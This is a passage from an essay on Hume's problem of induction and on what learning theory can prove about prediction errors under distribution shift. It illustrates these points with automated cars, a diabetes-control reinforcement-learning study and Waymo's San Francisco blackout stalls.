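4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction. In Hume's words, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change".
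5. Any probable argument for the principle presupposes the principle.
6. An argument for a claim may not presuppose that claim.
7. If there is no argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the observed loaves to the next one.
8. An inference without such a chain of reasoning is not justified.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out proving the principle by logic alone, and premises 5 and 6 rule out supporting it by experience. Some scholars doubt that Hume held premise 8. They read him as explaining how the mind works, since he goes on to attribute induction to custom, a natural instinct that he thinks serves people well.

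The operator of the automated car faces the same problem. She may point out that the radius set in each of the last five years achieved its guaranteed coverage in the following year. This is good evidence for next year only if next year resembles the last five, which is what she is trying to show.

An earlier edition of the same entry, Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, describes exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's principle, because it makes the order of past and future observations irrelevant to their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if one distribution had been picked at the start and every observation drawn from it independently. So when the operator assumes exchangeability, she assumes that the distribution never changes, even if she doesn't know what it is.

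### Goodman and the meaning of "alike"

Even someone who grants that the future resembles the past has to specify in what respect. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect this to continue indefinitely. Nelson Goodman made the point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to an object if it is observed before a certain time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. All emeralds observed before t have been green, so all of them have also been grue. These observations fit both patterns equally well, but someone who extends the first will predict that emeralds first observed after t will be green, while someone who extends the second will predict that they will be blue.

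On 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. All the traffic data recorded before that day fitted both the rule "drivers keep left" and the rule "drivers keep left until 3 September 1967 and right afterwards". Swedes knew the second rule was the true one because the new law had been announced, and they could not have learned this from any amount of earlier traffic data.

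An engineer who assumes exchangeability therefore also has to choose which encounters to treat as exchangeable. These may be all encounters, or only those on the same type of road, in the same season or under the same traffic law. A log from one season under one law does not contain enough information to determine which choice is correct.

### Two worlds that no data can separate

Suppose a model predicts whether a vehicle on a side road will stop at the junction, and every recorded encounter took place on a dry road. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, A and B, which are identical on dry roads. On icy roads, vehicles always stop in world A and never stop in world B.

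Training therefore produces the same model in both. Let q be the share of icy encounters in which the model predicts a stop. Its error rate on ice is 1 − q in world A and q in world B, so

error in A + error in B = (1 − q) + q = 1

At least one of the two error rates is one half or more, and the same holds on average for a model that makes random choices. Tossing a coin gives an error rate of one half in both worlds, and no method has a better worst case. The argument does not depend on the number of dry-road encounters, so collecting more of them does not lower the worst-case error rate.

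If 1% of encounters in operation are on ice, the overall error rate is at least 0.5% in one of the two worlds. Suppose the engineer has tested the model on 300 million dry encounters without an error and claims an error rate of at most 10⁻⁸. The claim is correct for dry roads, but in the worse world the error rate over all roads is at least 500,000 times the claimed maximum.

Real drivers fall somewhere between these extremes. If the two possible worlds are instead ones where 90% or 60% of vehicles stop on ice, the possible harm is smaller, but dry-road data still cannot show which world is real. Choosing between them requires a premise from another source, such as knowledge of how tyres grip ice. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory that covers cases where training and operating distributions differ, use pairs of worlds like these.

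### The no-free-lunch theorems

The more inputs a learner has not seen, the more labellings fit its data. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of bowls of oats. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. A learner who has tasted six kinds still has two to predict, and four labellings fit everything tasted so far. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right under one of these labellings, one is right under two, and neither is right under the last, so its average error over the four is one half.

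David Wolpert proved a general version in the 1990s. There are m possible inputs and two labels, and a world specifies how probable each label is for each input. For every learning algorithm, every distribution of inputs and every sample size n smaller than m,

average over all worlds of (expected error on inputs outside the sample) = 1/2

The average weights all worlds equally, and the expectation is over the samples a world may produce. Wolpert excludes inputs the learner has already seen, but this makes little difference when there are many possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million training cases, Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the effect of this exclusion on expected error at less than about one in a million.

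Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible world is given the same weight. Cross-validation, which chooses the model that does best on held-back data, would then do no better on average than a procedure that chooses the one that does worst. Critics soon objected to the equal weights, which amount to labelling each unseen input by a separate toss of a fair coin. No observation then carries information about any other, so the theorem's premises already rule out learning.

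Wolpert replied that other weights need a justification too. For every set of weights that favours one algorithm, another set favours its rival, and he thought the user had to show which is correct. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified his own weights either, and that it is unclear what the probability of a world would mean. Their argument is stronger, because the theorem shows that it is logically possible for all algorithms to be equally good, as we would expect from Hume's fourth premise, but gives no reason to think that they are.

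A version in the standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David does not depend on the weights. For every learning algorithm, and every sample size n of at most half the number of inputs, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 1/4, although another algorithm has no error on it. The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs. A sample of n leaves at least half of them unseen, and the algorithm gets half of the unseen ones wrong on average over all labellings. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling must give an error that high. The proof uses equal weights only to show that such a labelling exists, and does not assume that they describe the world.

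The theorem is that every algorithm fails on some distribution, which may differ from one algorithm to the next. It does not follow that a single distribution defeats them all. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares how common success and failure are when a learner predicts the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. If success means making no further errors after some point, every method succeeds only on a countable set of sequences (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on an uncountable set. Belot also quotes an older result by Hilary Putnam that for every learning machine, one can build another that extrapolates every regularity the first one can and at least one more, so there is no best machine.

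In the textbook theorem, the training cases and the new cases come from the same distribution, so the test-set method still works. On a bad distribution the algorithm produces a bad model, which makes errors on the test cases, so the bound is high. The theorem limits what an engineer can promise before the test. The two-worlds example is more dangerous in practice because the test cases, like the training cases, come from dry roads, and the bound is low even though the model may fail on ice.

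### What learning theory proves

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to algorithms that take only data as input, while many standard algorithms also need a model from the user. By a model they mean a set of candidate rules, or a prior distribution, which expresses what the user assumes about the problem. In empirical risk minimisation, for example, the user supplies a finite set F of rules and the algorithm selects the one with the fewest errors on n training cases. Its expected error is higher than that of the best rule in F by at most

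√(ln|F| / (2n))

where |F| is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 training cases, this is 1.9 percentage points. With a million rules, it is 2.6. An algorithm that selects the rule with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in F. Anyone who has reason to think that F contains a good rule therefore has reason to minimise the errors.

This is consistent with Wolpert's average. If every unseen label is a coin toss, every rule in F has an error rate near one half, so it makes no difference which one the algorithm finds.

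The justification is harder to state for neural networks, which most modern forecasters use. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so choosing one assumes hardly anything about the function to be learned. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the training procedure tends to find simple solutions, so the assumption lies partly in the procedure, where an engineer cannot easily inspect it.

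Neither this bound nor the earlier ones solve Hume's problem, because learning theory proves only conditional statements. For example, the car's disc has its promised coverage if the calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable. The proof is demonstrative in Hume's sense, because it needs no experience. But to conclude anything about the next trip, the operator also needs the premise that the encounters are exchangeable, which is a factual claim about traffic she has not yet observed. This premise is a more precise form of the uniformity principle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise conclude that fully justifying what an algorithm has learned leads back to the original problem of induction.

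An engineer can test part of the exchangeability assumption. If the forecasting errors in this year's log are much larger than in last year's, the two sets of encounters are not exchangeable. If the errors are similar, that similarity is established only for the recorded encounters, and extending it to next year again requires the uniformity principle.

Engineers can ensure that the guarantee's assumption holds in one situation, when they draw both the calibration encounters and the new one at random from the same log. This works whatever the traffic was like, but they can't do it for next year's encounters, which aren't in the log yet.

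Donald Williams and David Stove tried to justify induction in general with a related argument. Most large samples have nearly the same proportions as the population they come from, so an observed sample probably does too. Critics reply that this holds only for random samples. According to Henderson, defenders answer that people may rely on the argument as long as they have no reason to think their sampling favoured some cases over others. A fleet operator has such a reason, because her log covers only the places and times in which her cars have driven.

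Bayesian methods need a similar premise. Littlewood and Strigini's 11/12 probability that a project will succeed after ten successes comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, after s successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(N + 2). Laplace's reasoning applies to balls drawn from an urn with a fixed but unknown share of white ones, so anyone who applies it to software projects or traffic must assume that they behave like those draws.

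The conditional theorem still improves on Hume's principle, which is too vague to check. An engineer can list and look for changes that could break the exchangeability of a particular set of scores, such as a new city, a new season or a software update.

### Norton's local facts

John Norton denies that all inductions share one principle. Bakshi's *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* describes Norton's "material theory", in which facts about a particular subject license particular inferences. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. A principle of crystallography justified this inference, and Curie did not have to assume that nature is uniform in general.

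Elliott Sober, who takes a similar view, argues that Hume made a logical error. Every induction requires some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction requires the same one. If different inductions rest on different facts, the reasoning need not be circular. But each fact needs its own support, usually from another induction, and this creates a regress. Sober thinks the regress still leaves the sceptic in a strong position. Samir Okasha suggests that a regress may be less bad than a circle. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, and he compares well-confirmed facts to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up.

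The material theory is the most useful reply to Hume for safety engineers, because it focuses attention on the particular fact that justifies each extrapolation. Tyres have limited grip, so engineers can infer a limit on how hard any car can brake, including cars that nobody has recorded. No known fact similarly justifies inferring how often drivers yield in Boston from how often they yield in Phoenix. Here the theory gives engineers a reason to collect data in Boston, but it cannot replace those data.

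### Schurz's meta-induction

Hans Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show induction to be reliable and defended it as the best available bet. As Pitts (2023) summarises the argument in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, no method is guaranteed to predict the future, but induction will work if any method does. The obvious objection is that a soothsayer might succeed in a disorderly world where extrapolation fails.

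Gerhard Schurz's solution is to apply induction to the track records of the methods themselves. His meta-inductive method starts with a finite set of rival methods. In each round it predicts a weighted average of their predictions, giving weight only to those that have so far done better than itself. If the soothsayer keeps succeeding, the soothsayer receives the weight. When outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss function is convex, the following bound holds after n rounds:

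success rate of meta-induction ≥ success rate of the best method − √(m/n)

The constant m depends on the number of methods. The shortfall against the best method is called regret. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, so it does not require exchangeability. Wolpert had objected that Schurz's approach favours certain prior distributions over worlds. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) denies that the approach is tied to any of them. Online conformal methods, which adjust the radius after each observed error, have similar guarantees.

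The bound is an exception to the rule that guarantees need an assumption about the future, but it guarantees performance only relative to the other methods. If all the forecasters in the set learned on dry roads and all of them fail on ice, their weighted average can fail just as badly without violating the bound. The bound also tightens slowly. With m = 10, regret is at most 0.01 after 100,000 rounds, but reaching 10⁻⁸ would take 10¹⁷ rounds. And because the bound limits an average over many rounds, it does not rule out a fatal error in the first one.

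Schurz wants the result to justify ordinary induction as well. Inductive methods have the best record so far, so meta-induction favors them. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes this step, and Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a weaker condition than the one she attacks is enough. Bakshi raises a problem that looks harder to avoid, which is Goodman's "grue" applied to methods of prediction. For any date, one can define methods that agree with induction up to that date and disagree with it after. Their records up to that date are identical to induction's, so meta-induction gives no reason to prefer induction to them.

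Reichenbach's kind of argument has a further weakness in safety-critical uses. He compared the inductive reasoner to a man casting a net in an unexplored part of the sea, who might catch something and will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't try. Marc Lange objected that this presumes the man has nothing to lose by trying. With an automated car, a wrong prediction on the road can kill someone, and the operator can avoid that risk by leaving the car in the garage.

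### Solomonoff and simplicity

Another reply is that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief, a principle known as Occam's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a formal version that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It assigns a prior probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with higher probabilities for shorter programs, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. Every computable environment has a hypothesis in the set that fits it, so the method needs no assumptions specific to the problem.

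Rathmanner and Hutter call the equal weighting of worlds in the no-free-lunch theorems absurd. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is as likely to be white as black. This is convincing as a description of the actual world, but the evidence that the world is regular in this way comes from experience, so Hume's fifth premise applies to it. They acknowledge that critics have called a similar assumption in machine learning circular for this reason, and that nobody can compute Solomonoff's method exactly. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a language with "grue" as a basic term, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue would be shorter than the hypothesis that all emeralds are green.

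A preference for simplicity can also be dangerous. The shortest rule that fits the dry-road data is that vehicles stop at the junction, with no exception for ice. Occam's razor therefore favours world A, and a car that relied on that rule in world B would drive into the path of vehicles that slid through.

### Bridges, aircraft and mechanism

Our trust in bridges and aircraft also depends on induction, because logic does not rule out that the next batch of steel will behave unlike all earlier steel. Hume's argument alone is therefore no reason to trust learned predictors less than bridges. If learned predictors deserve less trust, it must be because the evidence for their particular assumptions is weaker.

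One possible difference is that engineers understand the mechanism of a bridge, while a learned predictor only fits data. Braking makes a good test. According to elementary mechanics, a car that brakes with its full grip on a level road stops within

d = v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. A second engineer knows no mechanics and fits the curve d = c × v² to braking tests on dry roads. If μ is 0.7 there, both predict that a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) will stop within 29 metres. On ice, with μ = 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres. The fitted curve still gives 29, while the physical formula gives 204 once someone has measured the friction.

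Both engineers had the same braking data, so the physical formula's advantage must come from the centuries of experiments on friction and motion behind it, which covered many materials and far more varied conditions than any set of braking tests. In this sense the formula is also fitted to data, but to much more of it. The formula separates the effect of friction from that of speed, so the engineer knows which quantity to measure again when the road changes.

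David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argue that a law of nature is the best explanation of an observed regularity, and that the law also applies to unobserved cases. Henderson reports the objection that a law limited to the region observed so far would explain the observations equally well. Foster answers that such a limit would be more mysterious than a universal law. But a mysterious limit is not a contradiction, so the fourth premise of Hume's argument still holds.

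Physical models have also failed when conditions changed in ways that engineers overlooked. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight because of metal fatigue. The manufacturer had put a section of fuselage through many more pressurisation cycles than either aircraft had flown. But it had earlier overloaded the same section in a strength test, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than in the airliners. The engineers did not realise until after the crashes that the test section and the airliners were not exchangeable.

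Knowing the mechanism helps less in forecasting what drivers will do, because no known law determines whether a driver will yield. Physics does limit where the vehicle can go. On a level road, tyres cannot accelerate a vehicle by more than about μg in any direction, so after t seconds it is within ½μgt² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, unless something hits it. For μ = 0.9 and three seconds, this is a disc about 40 metres in radius. The disc is valid for every driver and in both worlds, including on ice, where grip is lower. But its radius is 20 times that of the two-metre disc in the earlier test, and a car that had to stay out of such a disc around every other vehicle could not drive through a city.

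## Kinds of distribution shift and what can be proved without limits on them

A disc that is valid for every driver and every road surface is too wide to be useful, so an engineer has to assume that some things stay the same between the log and the road. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes. If x is the input and y the outcome, the probability of each combination factors in two ways:

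P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is the probability of an input x, and P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y given that input. P(y) is the probability of an outcome, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given that outcome.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. For example, the car meets more rain than the log contains, but traffic in the rain behaves as it did before. Suppose rain makes up 10% of logged encounters and 40% of those in operation, and the disc misses 0.5% of vehicles on dry roads and 3% in rain. The overall miss rate then rises from 0.75% to 1.5%. The engineer can calculate this from the old log by giving each encounter the weight

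w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is 4 for rain and 2/3 for dry roads. The weights make the estimate less precise, because a few encounters now count for a lot. By the usual approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 logged encounters are worth only about 500.

Label shift means that P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Suppose the car's detector classifies road users from camera images, and a new city has more cyclists, who look just like those in the old one. A blurred outline appears in 30% of images of cyclists and 1% of images of other road users. If 2% of road users are cyclists, the outline belongs to a cyclist with probability 38%. If 10% are, the probability is 77%. A detector that picks the more likely class should therefore change its answer for this outline.

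The relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), can also change for other reasons. When the street lamps at a junction fail, drivers who approach at the usual speed may hesitate where they used to drive on. If the forecasting model receives only vehicle tracks and the road layout, the same input now leads to a different outcome. If it also received the state of the lamps, the failure would change the input. The type of shift therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as on what happens at the junction.

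Some guarantees allow the mix of situations to change as long as each situation stays the same. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) gives a formal guarantee of this kind for a method of combining models. The guarantee covers changes in the proportions of a fixed set of cells (a cell might be rain on a motorway), provided that the distribution within each cell is stable. In experiments, the method was also somewhat robust to changes over time and between subpopulations, but the guarantee does not cover those.

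### Inputs that never occurred before

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the log comes from a city without snow and the car moves to one with snow, the new distribution includes inputs outside the old support. The weight for a snowy encounter would have a zero denominator, and the log contains no snowy encounters to weight.

Reweighting combines miss rates that the engineer has measured, but nobody has measured the miss rate in snow, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%. If snow makes up 5% of the new encounters and the miss rate on the rest is 1%, the overall miss rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. As with the icy junction, more data without snow would not narrow this range.

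Inputs that are very rare in the log cause almost the same problem. If snow occurs in one in 100,000 logged encounters but one in ten encounters in operation, each logged encounter with snow has a weight of 10,000. A log of 100,000 encounters contains one with snow on average, and about 37% of logs of that size contain none.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this lack of coverage is typical of many problems with high-dimensional inputs. Almost every camera image differs from every logged image in at least one pixel, so Goodman's question of which cases count as alike arises here too.

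### The domain adaptation bound

Theorists of domain adaptation call the training distribution the source and the operating distribution the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard bound for yes-or-no predictions. Let H be the set of rules under consideration and h any rule in it. Then

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

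The engineer can estimate the source error from labelled source cases, meaning cases with known outcomes.

Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of rules in H. The engineer can estimate d from inputs alone, without knowing any outcomes in the new city. The largest gap is never larger than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

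The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It is large when no rule in H has low error on both distributions.

Suppose each rule predicts that a vehicle will stop at a junction if its approach speed is below some cutoff. Two rules then disagree only on speeds between their cutoffs. If 20% of logged vehicles approach at 20 to 40 km/h, compared with 35% in the new city, and no other speed range differs more, ½d is 0.15. Suppose also that the chosen rule errs on 2% of the log, while the best common rule errs on 1% of the log and 2% of vehicles in the new city. The bound on the chosen rule's error in the new city is then 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.03, or 20%.

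The proof compares h with this best common rule, h*.

1. On the target, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus both errors of h*, which together are λ.

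However, λ depends on outcomes in the target. The following example adapts one from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) to the car. The logged speeds are odd numbers from 1 to 49 km/h, and a new sensor reports only even numbers from 2 to 50, with all speeds in each set equally common. Any range of speeds contains nearly the same share of both sets, so ½d is only 0.04. Every vehicle in the log stopped. λ is 0 if every vehicle in the new city also stops, and 0.96 if none does. Both cases have the same log and the same new speeds, so λ cannot be calculated from them.

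The engineer therefore needs target labels, here records of whether vehicles in the new city stopped. But if she had enough labels to estimate λ closely, she could also measure the target error of h directly and would no longer need the bound.

### The impossibility theorems

Perhaps a better algorithm could succeed even when d or λ is large. Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál tested this idea for algorithms that receive labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels. They also granted the algorithm covariate shift, so any given input has the same outcome probabilities in both places. Their two theorems cover every such algorithm and all sample sizes:

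- **Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough.** For every ε > 0, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs with the following property. For any algorithm, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε, but the algorithm's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. On some set of inputs, the rules in H must pick out more than two different subsets, each inside the next, as speed cutoffs do.
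- **Covariate shift and a small d are not enough.** The same failure can occur with d ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε. The condition is that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The probability of 1/2 is over the random draw of the samples. Both proofs use a pair of worlds, like the pair with the icy junction, in which an algorithm's two error rates add up to 1.

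Assuming covariate shift helps so little because the assumption only restricts outcomes for inputs that occur in both training and deployment. In the sensor example, no speed occurs in both, so the assumption holds whether or not the new vehicles stop. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and deployment samples. Almost any pattern of outcomes in the samples is then compatible with covariate shift.

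They also show that reweighting can make a model much worse. In a version for the car, each rule predicts that a driver on a side road will stop if the gap in the main-road traffic is shorter than some cutoff. In the log, drivers stop for the shortest 97% of gaps and drive on for the next 2%. The longest 1% all occurred at night, when a flashing red signal made drivers stop. The best cutoff for the whole log falls just above the shortest 97% of gaps and is wrong only about the night cases.

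Now the car operates only at night. Reweighting gives all the weight to the night cases and produces a rule that always predicts a stop. This rule is always right if the signal still flashes, and always wrong if the city has switched the signal off and drivers no longer stop. The old rule is right exactly when the reweighted one is wrong. The engineer's log and the new gap lengths are the same in both cases. Assuming covariate shift would settle the choice, but here that means assuming that the signal still flashes.

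### Assumptions that make learning possible again

If d and λ are both small, even the simplest algorithm, which minimises errors on the source, has a low target error, provided H contains a good rule and there are enough data. Ben-David and colleagues add that the covariate shift assumption is redundant when d and λ are small. An engineer can check d, but without target labels she has to use her knowledge of traffic to argue that λ is small.

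She might instead assume that outcomes change gradually with the input. This rules out vehicles stopping at 29 km/h but not at 30, so results at odd speeds are evidence about even ones. The assumption helps much less with snow, because nothing in the log is close to it.

More data can help when the assumptions are strong enough. Even then, Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some of the settings they study, most of these samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect.

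A correct formula with unknown constants can extend a prediction to new support. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem for the case where the same formula and constants describe outcomes in both places. Under further conditions, the extra target error is at most proportional to

Tr(I_target × I_source⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source cases and each I is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one case reveals about the constants. Take the formula for braking distance, c × v², with equal measurement noise at all speeds. A test at speed v reveals information about c in proportion to v⁴. Predicting distances at twice the tested speed therefore takes 16 times as many tests for the same precision. On ice, c itself is different, so the theorem does not apply.

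A popular alternative is to train a network to extract features whose distribution is the same in source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows with a counterexample that this does not guarantee low target error either. For example, suppose the only feature is whether a vehicle's brake lights are on, and they are on for half of all vehicles on both dry and icy roads. On dry roads, the braking vehicles stop before the junction and the others drive into it. On ice, the braking vehicles slide into it too. The feature has the same distribution in both places and perfectly predicts which vehicles stop on dry roads, but the same predictor is wrong for half the vehicles on ice.

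### Insulin advice for new patients

The theorems describe the worst case, and real shifts need not be that bad. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that the performance of deep networks declines only gradually as inputs move further from the training distribution. But even a gradual decline can lead to a safety limit being broken, as a simulation study of diabetes treatment found.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that learn by trial and error while keeping the expected penalty for unsafe outcomes below a limit. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient, who may not follow the recommendations. The patients covered three treatment groups (type 1 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations,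 each algorithm trained on one patient in one-day episodes. Kwon and colleagues then tested it on nine other patients per diabetes type over seven days.

Patients differ in how they absorb and respond to insulin, and the controller cannot observe these traits. The same readings and dose can therefore lead to different glucose levels in different patients, so a shift from one patient to another is mainly a change in P(y | x).

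The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the study's safety targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. On new patients, all seven missed both targets. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, from an average of 86% to 75%, or about two and a half more hours a day outside the range. The eighth, PCPO, had never learned the task and stayed below 40% on both groups.

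Kwon and colleagues then added a runtime shield, which checks the controller's recommendations before the patient receives them. A learned model, adjusted to each patient's recent readings, forecasts glucose for the most likely doses combined with different meals. The shield makes a recommendation less probable if forecast glucose leaves a safe range. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates regardless of the forecast.

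| Treatment group | Average gain in time in range | Algorithms above 80% without shield | Algorithms above 80% with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 points | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 points | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 points | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

These averages and counts are calculated from the results for each algorithm. The abstract highlights gains of 13 to 14 points, which occurred with two algorithms in the group with type 2 diabetes and a pump. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, which is close to the average that excludes the two algorithms the shield made slightly worse. Among patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under three algorithms.

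Under the shield's own theorem, if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than a margin ε with probability at most α, then a permitted action keeps glucose above the danger limit with probability at least 1 − α. But the bound on overestimation has to hold for the new patient, so the guarantee depends on the forecasting model remaining accurate enough under the shift. The tested shield is also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it makes risky actions less likely without excluding them and suspends its forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid overreacting to noise.

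The study is good evidence that meeting a constraint in training does not guarantee meeting it on other patients. Training on one patient is a severe test, though, so the size of the drop is probably a poor guide to how a controller trained on hundreds would perform. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the shield's forecasts, and that real use would need clinical validation.

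### Larger models and extreme weather

Making a model larger does not reliably reduce the loss. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) varied the size of ordinary image classifiers on two datasets with natural shifts. On FMoW, where the task is to identify land use in satellite images from later years, going from 50 to 101 layers helped, but further increases did not. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, size made no difference. These comparisons did not vary the range of places or hospitals in the training data, which may matter more than size.

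The evidence from weather forecasting is more mixed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), found that physics-based models outperform AI models on record-breaking extremes. But *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved on a leading physics-based system in several respects. Their relative advantage on a standard score for probabilistic forecasts was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe.

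The two results are compatible. Cyclones are rare, but decades of weather records contain many of them, whereas a record-breaking value is outside the range previously recorded at that location. The results fit the distinction between rare inputs and inputs outside the support of the training data, but the studies differ in other ways and do not establish that this distinction explains the results.

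### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sent a confirmation request to a remote worker and waited for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

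Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

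The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all at dark signals. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis is probably a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

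Most of the cars' individual decisions seem to have been sound. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software fault in the cars. Dark signals were a familiar input that had become much more common, but hundreds of cars had not needed help at the same time before.

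Error rates for single encounters do not reveal this kind of failure. Suppose remote operators can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute there is hardly any queue, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars a minute and reaches 275 after 55 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car. The waiting cars also added to the congestion that other Waymo cars then met. This is an example of policy-induced shift, which is caused by the system's own actions.

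Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Both changes prepare for a repeat of the San Francisco outage. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet can also handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

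A year later, in November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it offers no evidence about how the cars behave in a closed freeway lane.

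## Guarantees that assume a limit on the shift

No algorithm can guarantee a low error rate under every possible shift, but an engineer can prove a bound if she assumes a limit on how much the new distribution differs from the old one. How much the bound rises depends on how she measures that difference. The choice of measure matters most for the very small failure rates that safety-critical systems need.

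### A small shift and a small failure rate

Suppose an engineer has certified that a car fails in at most one encounter in a million under the conditions of its log. She expects conditions to change a little and assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.01. Since this distance limits how much the probability of any event can change,

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + total variation distance ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 0.01

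The new bound is about 10⁻², ten thousand times the certified rate. A real shift can raise the failure rate this much. If 1% of the new encounters take place in snow, the log contains no snow, and the car always fails in snow, then the distance is 0.01 and the car fails in just over 1% of encounters. To keep the bound at two in a million, the engineer would have to justify a distance of at most one in a million.

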